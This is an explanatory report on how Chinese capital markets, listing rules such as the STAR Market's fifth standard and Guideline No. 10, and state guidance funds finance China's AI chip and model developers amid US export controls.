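# How China's capital markets shape its AI compute buildup and the AI race with the United States

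## What is being built, and how do Chinese companies raise money?

China is building its own supply of computing power for artificial intelligence, and part of the money comes from investors who buy shares. Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, measured in chips or in calculations per second. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that specialise in the calculations AI models need. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the strongest accelerators, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Chinese companies are therefore designing and manufacturing substitutes. This work is costly, and many of the companies are young and lose money, so their pace depends at least partly on who will fund them and on what terms. How much it depends on funding is disputed.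 Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in her essay *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that the supply of funding is not what holds Chinese AI back.

### One accelerator, from design to model

Huawei's Ascend 910C is a convenient chip to follow through its supply chain, because it was recently used to produce a large Chinese model. The first step is design. Engineers at Huawei, the Shenzhen telecoms company, lay out the circuits with specialised software, a field that American companies dominate. Huawei's domestic rivals include Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*), along with a younger group of GPU designers that includes Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX.

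The layout then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. China's largest is SMIC, which makes AI chips for Huawei on a 7-nanometre process (the number labels a generation of manufacturing, and lower numbers mean denser circuits). Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading foundry, pioneered that generation in 2018 and has since introduced several newer ones. *Semiconductors*, an overview from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, puts SMIC roughly five years behind TSMC at 7 nanometres. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

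An accelerator also needs memory beside it, or the processor sits idle waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, supplies that data quickly. CXMT, in Hefei, is China's main maker of ordinary working memory and the fourth-largest in the world by capacity, according to MERICS. HBM is harder to make. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that, as of late November 2026, no Chinese manufacturer produced it in volume and Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer.

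Next, a specialist packaging company joins the processor and the memory stacks into one module and tests it. China is strong in packaging, and JCET is its largest packaging company. The modules go into servers, and a data centre links thousands of servers with fast connections. China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, runs such centres, as do Alibaba and other internet companies.

The last link in the chain is the model developer, which in this case was again China Telecom. In early December 2026 it released Xing 4.1 Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It used 8,192 Ascend 910C chips for everything from the first training run to everyday use. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported this in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*, drawing on the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Meituan, a food-delivery platform, had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on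 50,000 Chinese accelerators by June. Better-known developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax are mostly separate companies that have to buy or rent their compute.

### What the United States restricts

The United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 by adding it to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American suppliers may not freely supply. Controls on China as a whole began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, required licences for advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded with slower versions for China, the A800 and H800, and in October 2023 BIS tightened its thresholds to cover those too. In December 2024 BIS added controls on HBM and advanced packaging tools, put 140 more Chinese and China-linked organisations on the Entity List,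 and widened a rule covering goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the full sequence up to September 2025.

The United States has both tightened and loosened its export rules for finished chips since 2025. BIS began to require a licence for Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, then approved its sale in August 2025 in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). A Commerce official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By early November about 600,000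 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Russian report that cites Reuters (ServerNews, *Таможня не даёт добро*, 2026). In mid-November BIS extended its controls to rented compute. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Nvidia's acting chief executive said the same week that the company would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

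China's way out of these constraints is compute independence, the ability to train and run competitive AI models at scale on chips whose supply the United States cannot cut off. This requires more than using Chinese chips, because a chip with a Chinese name can still depend on a foreign factory or on memory of unknown origin. China Telecom's model meets part of the definition, since it was trained on domestically designed chips. But Huawei has used intermediary design firms to get Ascend chips from TSMC, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Washington can close that kind of route. Independence also requires scale. Li reported in July 2026 that domestic accelerators had passed half of the Chinese market, while Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. In December, MiniMax founder Yan Junjie called the shortage of compute the biggest constraint on his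 company's new M4 model, which he scored 50 out of 100.

### Why bank loans do not suit young chip companies

Chinese companies borrow far more than they raise from shareholders. According to the RAND study *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), corporate bank loans stood at 183 trillion yuan (roughly $26 trillion) in August 2025, corporate bonds at 33.5 trillion and the equity financing of non-financial companies at 12 trillion. Loans make up about 80% of the total and equity about 5%.

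Banks dominate corporate financing largely because the state owns the biggest ones and steers the economy through them. Regulators have required banks to increase lending to manufacturers by double-digit percentages, and in 2024 the central bank combined earlier schemes into a 500 billion yuan facility that refinances loans for technology and new equipment. Companies can also borrow cheaply. DiPippo and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that borrowing below market rates was worth more than 2% of revenue to Chinese firms in 2023, a higher ratio than in any other region surveyed. But they find that loans matter most to heavy industry and state-linked companies, so lending often strengthens incumbents. They judge that credit works well for adding capacity or replacing machines but poorly for long, uncertain research.

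Bank loans suit chip designers poorly because a lender earns only interest if the borrower succeeds and may recover little if it fails. A bank that lends to a steel mill can take the mill if the loan goes bad, whereas a chip designer's main assets are its engineers and its unfinished designs. If a bank makes ten equal one-year loans to such designers and three fail with nothing left to seize, then to match the return on ten safe loans at 4%, it must charge the rate r at which 7 × (1 + r) = 10 × 1.04, which is almost 49%. Interest that high would cause some of the other seven to fail too. A shareholder suffers the same three failures but owns part of the surviving companies, and if one of them grows twentyfold, the losses hardly matter. Many Chinese companies avoid the problem by investing out of their own profits, but a start-up that has no profits needs equity.

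### The retreat of dollar venture capital

For most of the 2000s and early 2010s that equity came from abroad. A venture capital fund collects money from outside investors, its limited partners, and buys stakes in young unlisted companies. It gets the money back at the exit, usually an initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public. Funds such as IDG Capital and Sequoia China brought this model to China. Kwan explains in *China’s VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital* how the model got around Chinese limits on foreign ownership. Foreigners held shares in an offshore company, often in the Cayman Islands, that controlled the Chinese business and its profits through a set of contracts. The offshore company could then list in the United States. Alibaba and Tencent both grew with foreign money of this kind.

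Foreign investors then pulled back from Chinese venture capital. Deals involving them fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture deals in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023, according to Wang. These figures count the full value of any round with a foreign participant, so they overstate how much foreigners invested, but the decline is clear. *2024 Greater China Private Capital Breakdown* (Gao, 2024), a report from the data company PitchBook, puts the share at 16.9% for the first half of 2024, in a region that includes Hong Kong and Taiwan. Kwan instead measures the capital raised by both private equity and venture funds, and finds that the foreign share fell from 91% in 2006 to 2% in 2025.

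Washington's limits on investment only partly explain the fall in dollar venture funding for Chinese companies, which began before them. Venture deals in dollars fell by 67.6% in 2022, to $18 billion, while deals in yuan fell by 36.3%, according to Axios' *China's venture investing had a rough 2022* (2023). President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese chip, AI and quantum companies in August 2023. The order took effect only in January 2025, but many firms split off or shrank their China business in anticipation, and Sequoia had announced the separation of its Chinese arm two months before the order. Beijing had done much of the damage in 2021, when it fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan, moved against other internet companies, and opened a security probe into the ride-hailing company DiDi around its New York listing, which ended with DiDi leaving the exchange. An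 American law that threatened to delist Chinese companies over audit disputes also made New York less attractive.

Venture funding also slumped worldwide. S&P Global (2024) found that the value of funding rounds in mainland companies that included US venture capital fell by 52% in 2023, to $3.93 billion. Venture funding inside the United States fell by 43.6% in the first ten months of 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *China venture capital funding plunges amid slowing economy*. The two figures come from different databases, but they suggest that much of the 2023 drop had little to do with China. China differs in that its dollar funding did not recover. Dollar funds raised nearly 14% of Chinese venture money in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025, and in 2024 state-owned investors supplied 82% of new limited-partner contributions, by Wang's account.

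### Where companies sell shares, and who lets them

With New York mostly closed to Chinese listings, a fund that backs a Chinese chip company now has to look to the mainland or Hong Kong for a way to sell its stake. Mainland exchanges trade A-shares, and mainland companies that list in Hong Kong issue H-shares. The exchanges serve different kinds of companies and changed how they approve listings at different times.

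| Venue | Companies it mainly serves | IPOs by registration since |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai main board | Large, established companies | 2023 |
| STAR Market, Shanghai | Technology companies with heavy research spending, some of them before profit | 2019 |
| ChiNext, Shenzhen | Smaller, fast-growing companies | 2020 |
| Beijing Stock Exchange | Small and medium-sized innovative companies | 2021 |
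| Hong Kong | Mainland and international companies | Separate rules and regulator |

The last column marks a change in who judges companies that want to list. Under the older approval system, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which oversees the mainland stock markets, judged whether a company deserved to list. Under registration, the company publishes detailed information about itself, the exchange reviews the application, the CSRC registers the offering, and investors have more say over the price. DiPippo and colleagues describe this as a shift from approval to disclosure.

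The state still influences which companies can list. On the STAR Market, the exchange checks whether a company's documents are honest and whether it counts as "hard technology", using indicators of its scientific strength. In 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, tightened the requirements for IPOs across the mainland while repeating its support for listings that serve technological self-reliance. Mainland companies that want to list in Hong Kong must also file with the CSRC.

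Companies on the STAR Market had raised nearly 1.1 trillion yuan by August 2025, compared with 4.6 trillion on Shanghai's ordinary market and 2.9 trillion on Shenzhen's over the same period. The Beijing exchange is small, and its average new listing in 2025 raised about 333 million yuan, which would cover little of a chip company's spending. Hong Kong has mattered more for AI. Zhipu, MiniMax, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX all listed there within eight days in January 2026 and raised $2.4 billion in total, according to another PitchBook study, *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026). Tng and George attribute the cluster to faster approvals in Hong Kong, political pressure against listing in the United States, and a share index that had risen by more than half from its 2024 low.

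### Three channels, and two payers outside them

Chinese AI and chip companies now raise outside money mainly through three channels. The first is listings, meaning IPOs and later share sales by companies already on an exchange. The second is state investment funds, which buy stakes long before a listing and sometimes keep them long after. The third is individual investors, who trade on their own account and whose demand helps set the price at which everyone else can sell. These channels depend on each other, since a state fund usually needs a company to list before it can recover its money, and a listing needs buyers.

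Large internet platforms and Huawei pay for AI compute mostly without raising money in capital markets. Platforms such as Alibaba, Tencent and the unlisted ByteDance can buy accelerators with income from their existing businesses. Huawei has no listed shares. It funds its Ascend designs from within the group, and its investment arm, Hubble, holds stakes in 97 other companies, by MERICS's count. A fall in share prices therefore affects the country's leading accelerator designer only indirectly, through its suppliers and customers.

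## Which AI and chip companies do the listing rules let in?

A chip designer or model developer that cannot fund itself from an existing business needs an exchange that accepts loss-making companies. On the mainland, that mostly means Shanghai's STAR Market. Its written standards have allowed such companies since it opened in 2019, but hardly any got in for almost two years from September 2023. Admission also depends on which companies regulators want at the time, and since mid-2025 they have wanted AI and chip companies.

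### The five listing standards

An applicant to the STAR Market has to meet one of five standards. Each sets a minimum expected market value, which is the likely share price multiplied by the number of shares after the IPO, and most add a test of revenue. These are the terms for an ordinary mainland company:

| Standard | Minimum expected value (yuan) | Minimum revenue in the latest year (yuan) | Other condition |
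|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion | None with two profitable years; 100 million with one | Two years' profit totalling at least 50 million, or a profit in the latest year |
| Second | 1.5 billion | 200 million | Three-year research spending of at least 15% of three-year revenue |
| Third | 2 billion | 300 million | Operating cash flow of at least 100 million over three years |
| Fourth | 3 billion | 300 million | None |
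| Fifth | 4 billion | None | State approval of the main product, a large market and milestone results |

The listing standards require a higher market value from companies with weaker financial results. Only the first standard requires a profit. Chip and model developers easily pass the second standard's research test, because many spend more on research than they earn in revenue. So a loss-making chip designer with annual revenue of 200 million yuan (about $30 million) usually doesn't need the fifth standard, which matters to companies with less revenue or none.

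The fifth standard suited drug makers best. A drug company can spend a decade on trials before its first sale, but outsiders can track its progress because it needs the state's permission to start each trial. The standard requires a drug maker to have at least one core product cleared for phase II trials. According to 21st Century Business Herald's *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型* (2026), all 20 companies that had used the standard by mid-2025 were drug developers. Chips and AI models had no equivalent of the phase II permit, so exchange officials had little evidence for judging whether an AI company without revenue had achieved anything.

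Meeting a listing standard only allows a company to apply. First, a securities firm spends some months training the company's directors and putting its governance in order, which Chinese reports call tutoring, and the local CSRC office checks the result. The company then files, and a listing committee at the exchange votes on the application. The exchange's STAR Market review rules give priority to companies that fit national strategy and own key technology.

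### Closed in 2023, reopened in 2025

Suzhou Zelgen, a drug maker, became the first loss-making company to list on the STAR Market in January 2020, and more than 50 followed. On 27 August 2023 the CSRC announced that it would temporarily slow the pace of IPOs. It wanted to protect a weak market, because new shares compete with existing ones for investors' money. Quan (2025), in *Restarting IPOs for Unprofitable Companies*, dates the last listing under the fifth standard to June 2023 and the last by any loss-making company to 14 September, when the network-chip maker Centec began trading. The CSRC kept all five standards but stopped letting loss-making applicants through, and few companies applied.

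In October 2023 Washington added Moore Threads, a Beijing GPU company, to the Entity List, which cut off its access to TSMC's factories. The company had to look for new suppliers, risking higher costs and slower research. At the same time, the main domestic market for its shares was shut. Two other AI chip designers, Biren and Enflame, registered for pre-listing tutoring in August and September 2024 without knowing when the market would reopen. Biren later listed in Hong Kong instead.

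The reopening began in March 2025, when the CSRC spoke of "prudently" restoring the fifth standard. That spring the exchanges began asking banks about technology companies that might list. On 18 June the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, announced a reform package at the Lujiazui Forum, an annual finance conference in Shanghai, and the exchange issued detailed rules on 13 July.

The package created a growth tier, a separate section of the STAR Market for companies not yet profitable. Global Times' *SSE releases guidelines on setting up of a sci-tech growth tier* (2025) reported that 32 companies already on the board would move into the tier, which would have no extra entry threshold. The tier mainly serves to warn investors, since a company's ticker carries the letter U until it makes a profit. The package also revived the fifth standard and extended it to AI, commercial spaceflight and the "low-altitude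 economy" of drones and air taxis.

Under pre-review, a company with sensitive technology can now have the exchange examine its application before the documents become public. A chip designer under US sanctions has reason to want this, since a prospectus can reveal its suppliers to the US government. The exchange also began to count investment by "senior professional" institutions, meaning funds that meet its qualifications, as evidence in favour of companies using the fifth standard. This gives it an outside opinion on technology that its own staff may not be able to assess.

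The first company approved was again a biotechnology firm, Healthgen, which makes proteins from plants and won approval under the fifth standard on 1 July 2025. Yicai's *China Approves Star Market IPOs for More Unprofitable Tech Firms* lists two more loss-making companies that followed in August, one of them a chip supplier. Shenzhen's ChiNext board had published its own rules for unprofitable companies in February 2023, but none had listed there by July 2025.

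### Moore Threads

Moore Threads was the reform's first prominent AI case. The exchange accepted its application on 30 June 2025, and the listing committee approved it on 26 September, 88 days later by the count in Niu (2025), *Sci-Tech Innovation Accelerates Again*. The company planned to raise 8 billion yuan and began trading that December.

Press accounts disagree about which listing standard Moore Threads used. Yicai names it and its Shanghai rival MetaX among the loss-making companies applying outside the fifth standard. Caixin's *China Reopens the Door for Loss-Making Tech Startups to Go Public* (2025) places both under the fifth standard. But the English summary that does so is weak evidence on this detail, because it gives Moore Threads the losses that Quan, also writing for Caixin, reports for MetaX, and vice versa.

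Moore Threads' accounts favour Yicai's version, because they show the company had no reason to use the fifth standard. Its revenue was 432 million yuan in 2024, up from 45.8 million in 2022, and it spent 3.8 billion on research from 2022 to 2024, according to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025). The 2024 revenue is above the 200 million yuan the second standard requires and the 300 million the fourth requires. Even if 2023 revenue had matched that of 2024, three-year revenue would have been about 910 million yuan, so research spending was more than four times revenue, against a required 15%. A company that can sell 8 billion yuan of new shares is also worth more than the 3 billion minimum.

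If that is right, China's best-known young GPU designer was able to list because the informal freeze ended, not because the fifth standard was revived. The freeze had covered every loss-making company, whichever standard it met. An unannounced change in the regulator's attitude can therefore admit or exclude a whole industry, while a new listing rule for AI companies can change very little.

### Encouragement before filing

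Caixin describes the reopened system as "invitation-only". Officials first hold private talks with the banks that would underwrite the shares, and companies file if the exchange has tacitly encouraged them. Officials favour strategic sectors such as semiconductors and biotechnology, and look for respected institutional investors among the shareholders. The published standards don't include this process or these preferences.

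The filter moves the main decision to a stage that leaves no public record. A company that the exchange discourages never files, so it isn't counted as a rejection, and approval rates among those that do file will look high. Review times are also hard to interpret because they exclude any talks before the application. The 88 days that Moore Threads waited, for example, cover only the formal review.

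The preference for well-known institutional shareholders also probably favours companies that already have strong connections. Moore Threads' backers included HongShan, the former Chinese arm of Sequoia, and a fund in which the state carrier China Mobile had invested. Since the state now dominates Chinese venture funding, this preference largely favours companies that some part of the state has already picked. A good chip designer with little-known backers could meet every numerical threshold in the table and still have to wait to list.

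A reasonable defence of screening is that officials can quietly turn away weak companies, which may spare individual investors some losses. These investors will buy many of the shares and are badly placed to judge a GPU. Of the 54 companies that had listed on the STAR Market before making a profit, 22 had become profitable by July 2025, but Caixin counted 22 trading below their issue price, some at about half of it. But officials have no special skill in valuing chip architectures either, and under the registration system investors were supposed to make that judgment from published information.

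### What Guideline No. 10 requires of model developers

The 2025 reform had extended the fifth standard to AI without defining what an AI company must have achieved. On 17 June 2026, the day Wu announced the extension at the Lujiazui Forum, the Shanghai Stock Exchange defined this for large-model companies in its Guideline No. 10 (2026). The guideline applies to companies whose main business is developing large AI models, providing them as a service or building applications on them, whether the models are general or for a single industry. It does not cover chip designers, who still have to fit the general wording of the standard.

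The fifth standard requires a minimum value of 4 billion yuan, or about $591 million at the exchange rate in Shen (2026), *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*. This minimum excludes few serious contenders. For example, ModelBest, a Beijing developer of small models that run on phones and in cars, was valued at more than 20 billion yuan by mid-2026.

On technology, the applicant must show a clear advantage and major research results, or be leading one of the state's priority AI projects. The guideline lists the evidence the applicant should discuss: the model's size and abilities, its robustness and safety, progress on multimodal models and agents, data handling, and rankings over the past year in leading evaluations in China and abroad. A developer of a specialised model must also show deep knowledge of its industry and real use of the model there. The use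 of rankings is a little worrying, because developers can tune a model to a public benchmark and now have a possible listing as a reason to do so.

The most selective condition is that, when applying, a company must have launched at least one large model that users have adopted at scale. The guideline sets no numerical threshold for scale. The company makes its case using its number of users or devices, recent calls to the model, download rankings in AI developer communities and examples of business use. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026) explains that the exchange requires large-scale use because it is evidence that the product can make money.

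Guideline No. 9, which the exchange wrote for commercial rocket companies, sets a much harder test. A rocket company must have put a payload into orbit with a medium or large rocket that uses reusable technology, which is a yes-or-no question. Under the "large-scale application" test, the exchange decides case by case how many users are enough, which gives the officials who run the informal filter more discretion. A research laboratory with no released product fails that test however highly investors value it.

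A developer must also have obtained the permits and completed the assessments and registrations that Chinese law requires before it offers its model to the public. For a chatbot, this mainly means registering with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which has reviewed public generative AI services since 2023. A developer whose model fails that review cannot list by this route, so the regulator can in effect veto the listing.

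The company must also rank near the top of its industry and be recognized by others in the market. In the drafting notes published with the guideline, the exchange makes investment by senior professional institutions an important factor here. Caixin had described this as an informal preference a year earlier, and it now appears in an official document, at least for model developers. A late entrant with a good model but no prominent backers would struggle to list.

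The remaining conditions look easier to meet. The applicant needs a clear target market with large potential demand and a definite plan for earning money from it. It must comply with rules on national security, data, privacy, intellectual property, online content and competition and, if it does business abroad, with rules on technology exports and cross-border data. The rules for business abroad are a current concern for MiniMax, which earns about 60% of its revenue outside China. The prospectus must warn investors that the research or the business may fail, and the underwriters must check the company's claims and give a clear opinion on them.

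None of the guideline's fifteen articles concerns chips. The drafting notes cite the high cost of computing power as a reason to let model developers list, but a developer can meet the guideline whether it trains on Nvidia hardware in a foreign data centre or on Huawei's Ascend chips. Any effect of the listings on China's compute independence will depend on how developers choose to spend the money, or on pressure on them from outside the listing rules.

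### Does Zhipu need the new route?

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University and develops the GLM family of models. The Chinese press most often names Zhipu and MiniMax as the developers that benefit from Guideline No. 10. The *Shanghai Securities News* (上海证券报) article *科创板第五套标准扩围至大模型企业，智谱、MiniMax“回A”有望提速* reported that the guideline gave both companies more certainty about a mainland listing.

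Zhipu would have a strong case under the guideline. It has launched models and sells access to them at an annualised rate of about 1.7 billion yuan. On the day the exchange published the rules, it released GLM-5.2, which ranked first among generally available models on Code Arena, a test in which users compare models' web-design work blind. But its accounts suggest that it could qualify without the guideline. 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026) gives its 2025 revenue as 724 million yuan and its net loss as 4.7 billion. That revenue is more than twice what the fourth standard requires, and the standard does not require a profit. Zhipu also met the standard's minimum value, since investors valued it at HK$740 billion in mid-June.

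MiniMax, based in Shanghai, is in a similar position on revenue, with $79 million (more than 500 million yuan) in 2025. Its structure is more awkward because it is an offshore company with unequal voting rights, and the STAR Market has separate requirements for each.

The two companies first in line to list therefore need the fifth standard least. It could matter more to others on the *Shanghai Securities News*'s list of possible beneficiaries, including StepFun, the medical-model developer Baichuan and ModelBest. These private companies publish no regular accounts, so outsiders cannot easily tell which have less than 200 million yuan of revenue. The list also includes DeepSeek, which is in no hurry to go public. In June 2026 it confirmed its first outside funding round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. The outside investors received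 no voting rights.

### Hong Kong's route, and listing twice

Hong Kong's exchange created a separate listing route for technology companies in March 2023, when it added Chapter 18C to its rules. The chapter covers "specialist technology", including AI and semiconductors. A company with revenue of at least HK$250 million in its latest year counts as commercial, and needs an expected market value of HK$4 billion and research spending of at least 15% of its operating costs. A company with less revenue counts as pre-commercial, and needs an expected market value of HK$8 billion and a larger share of spending on research. The exchange lowered these value thresholds from HK$6 billion and HK$10 billion in September 2024, for three years. Both groups must already have substantial investment from experienced independent investors.

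In their 2024 accounts, the latest for a full year before their January 2026 listings, Zhipu and MiniMax fell on different sides of the revenue line for commercial companies. Their 2025 growth rates imply 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan (HK$335 million) for Zhipu, comfortably above the line, and about $30.5 million (HK$238 million) for MiniMax, just below it. Falling short made little difference to MiniMax, because its value was many times the higher minimum for companies below the line.

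Chapter 18C and the STAR Market's fifth standard both accept a high valuation and respected investors in place of profit. Unlike the fifth standard, Hong Kong does not require the applicant to lead its industry or carry out state projects, and a pre-commercial company can list before it has a product in wide use. A laboratory with no released product, which Guideline No. 10 shuts out, could at least apply in Hong Kong, subject to the usual CSRC filing.

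Hong Kong is also not clearly faster for a company that Shanghai wants to list. MiniMax filed confidentially in June 2025, and Yicai's *Chinese AI Firms MiniMax, Zhipu Clear Hong Kong IPO Hearings* (2025) reports that it passed its hearing on 17 December, a day after Zhipu. It began trading on 9 January 2026, more than six months after filing. Moore Threads went from accepted application to trading in Shanghai in a little over five months. Hong Kong's advantage in those years was that it accepted loss-making companies while Shanghai did not.

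Both model developers now want a second listing on the STAR Market. Bankers interviewed by the *Shanghai Securities News* argue that Hong Kong gives access to international money, while mainland investors value AI companies more highly and include long-term holders such as the national social security fund and industrial funds. The bankers stand to earn fees from a second listing, but their argument is plausible for a company that expects to spend heavily for years, since both markets are less likely to be closed to new fundraising at the same time than either one alone. An A-share listing would also let mainland savers buy into the companies more directly.

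### Where the applications stood in late 2026

Zhipu was furthest along. On 1 June its board approved a plan to raise up to 15 billion yuan on the STAR Market, with 12 billion for its general model, 2 billion for the platform customers use to access it and 1 billion for working capital. Its pre-listing tutoring had reached the final check by 17 June, and shareholders approved the plan on 22 June. When reports in early July suggested that Zhipu had withdrawn from tutoring, the company called them seriously inaccurate and said the tutoring was complete, as 可 (2026) reported in *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻*.

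Little public progress on the next stage had appeared by the end of November. Zhipu's monthly share return (Z.AI Co., 2026, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月*) recorded 263 million H-shares, 225 million unlisted shares and no A-shares. The exchange may be examining the company in pre-review, where outsiders would not see it, so the lack of public progress does not show that the plan has stalled. The wait did not leave Zhipu short of cash. In September it completed a financing of about $5 billion, more than twice what it hoped to raise in Shanghai, including a $2 billion sale of shares (TechNode, 2026, *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models*).

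MiniMax had not finished its pre-IPO tutoring and still had to prepare for the final check. It signed with CITIC Securities on 29 May, and in its second progress report, covering 10 July to 13 October, CITIC found that MiniMax had internal controls in place but could apply them better. According to 东方财富网's *MiniMax更新IPO辅导备案进展* (2026), MiniMax's Hong Kong shares had fallen from a peak of HK$1,330 to HK$185 by mid-October, close to their issue price of HK$165. Selling the same number of shares in Shanghai at around HK$185 would raise far less than it would have in March.

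ModelBest registered for tutoring in August, also with CITIC, and had not said which board it would choose, according to Gasgoo's *ModelBest Sprints for STAR Market, First On-Device Large Model Stock Awaits Listing* (2026). Its shareholders include Huawei's Hubble, China Telecom and a Beijing state fund for AI, the kind of shareholders that Guideline No. 10 favors.

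## How do state guidance funds place their money?

Many of the institutional shareholders that the Shanghai exchange favours are guidance funds, which bought their shares years before the listing. A government sets up a guidance fund with public money to steer other money, public and private, into industries it has chosen, and usually hires professional managers to pick the companies. Because the funds buy shares instead of giving subsidies, the state can in principle recover the money and reinvest it. DiPippo and colleagues count fewer than 100 guidance funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 by 2024. They link this growth to tight public budgets, as officials wanted to keep supporting favoured industries without spending more.

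### Promised money and paid money

Guidance funds had 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) of committed capital at the end of 2024, according to figures that Wang takes from the Chinese data company Zero2IPO. This is the combined registered capital of 2,178 funds, which is the amount their owners have agreed to contribute. Investors typically pay in instalments as the manager finds companies to buy, and those who run short may not pay at all. Excluding partnerships that build infrastructure, the total is 6.44 trillion yuan, against a target of 10.39 trillion.

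DiPippo and colleagues report commitments of 13 trillion yuan, about half of them invested. But the study they cite for this figure, Li and Ban (2025), in *Financing Technological Innovation in China*, gives 13 trillion yuan as the funds' target size.

Many funds never came close to their targets. DiPippo and colleagues report that by 2021 only 26% had reached their intended size and only about a third had made any investment. City funds hold about 42% of the capital that guidance funds have raised, and provincial funds hold another 38%. Many city and provincial governments relied on land sales, which collapsed with the property market after 2020, and some pledged money they could not deliver. AI companies also receive only part of what the funds invest, roughly a quarter on the best available estimate. Treating 7.7 trillion yuan as money available to Chinese AI therefore overstates the amount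 several times over.

### The Big Fund and the AI fund

The largest central fund for chips is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. The Ministry of Finance and the state-owned China Development Bank provided most of its money, and state companies such as China Tobacco and China Mobile added more. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 round is slightly larger than the first two combined, and Wang notes that it roughly matches the $52.7 billion that the US CHIPS and Science Act set aside for semiconductors. The comparison is loose because the American money comes as grants and tax credits, while the Big Fund buys shares and expects to sell them.

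The first phase went to chip manufacturers and their suppliers, including the foundry SMIC, the flash-memory maker YMTC, and the equipment makers NAURA and Piotech. The fund reported a return of 125% between 2014 and 2019 on that phase's investments in listed companies, which DiPippo and colleagues call an outlier among guidance funds. In 2022 corruption investigators accused senior managers of steering billions to favoured firms and embezzling state money.

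Phase three has shifted the emphasis from building chip factories toward packaging, manufacturing equipment and AI chips. Wang says the change came after ChatGPT's launch and aimed to produce more AI chips and chipmaking equipment. DiPippo and colleagues name equipment and chip design as the targets. The new targets closely match the areas that US export controls restrict. A new factory would be of little use if it could not buy the machines it needs.

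In January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls again, the Ministry of Finance and the industry ministry created a 60 billion yuan National AI Industry Investment Fund. It invests in young companies across the AI supply chain, from compute and data to robots and self-driving vehicles. Part of its money came from the Big Fund's 344 billion yuan third phase, so adding the two totals counts some of the money twice.

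### One yuan through three tiers

On 26 December 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, and the Ministry of Finance launched the newest national guidance fund, which invests in venture capital, with 100 billion yuan from the central government. Caixin Global's *China launches $14 billion state fund to back strategic tech industries* (2025) reported that officials hoped to mobilise 1 trillion yuan. Two months later a science ministry official gave the same sum as the fund's "estimated total scale", according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026). Reaching that total would require nine yuan from other sources for every yuan from the central government.

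A national fund company holds the money first. It has a 20-year life and instructions to invest early, in small firms, for the long term and in "hard technology". The company passes the money to three regional funds, which cover the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta, and Guangdong with Hong Kong and Macao. Local governments, state companies and financial institutions can add money to the regional funds.

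Reports of the regional funds' size conflict. *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025) gives more than 50 billion yuan in total, while China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms get green light* (2025) gives more than 50 billion each. Company-registry data, relayed in GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025), are closer to the second version. They show contributions of 29.6 billion, 47.1 billion and 45.05 billion yuan, or about 122 billion in total. If all 100 billion of central money went into the regional funds, other investors had added only 22 billion at that point, making 1.22 yuan in the funds for each central yuan.

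Next, the regional fund puts the yuan into a sub-fund. The regional fund may not be the largest investor, so the sub-fund's manager must also raise money elsewhere. At least 70% of the sub-fund must go to seed or early-stage companies. Sub-funds may average no more than 1 billion yuan, a limit meant to keep them investing in small companies. Officials plan more than 600 sub-funds. The regional funds can also invest directly, and at the launch they signed preliminary agreements with 49 sub-funds and 27 companies or projects.

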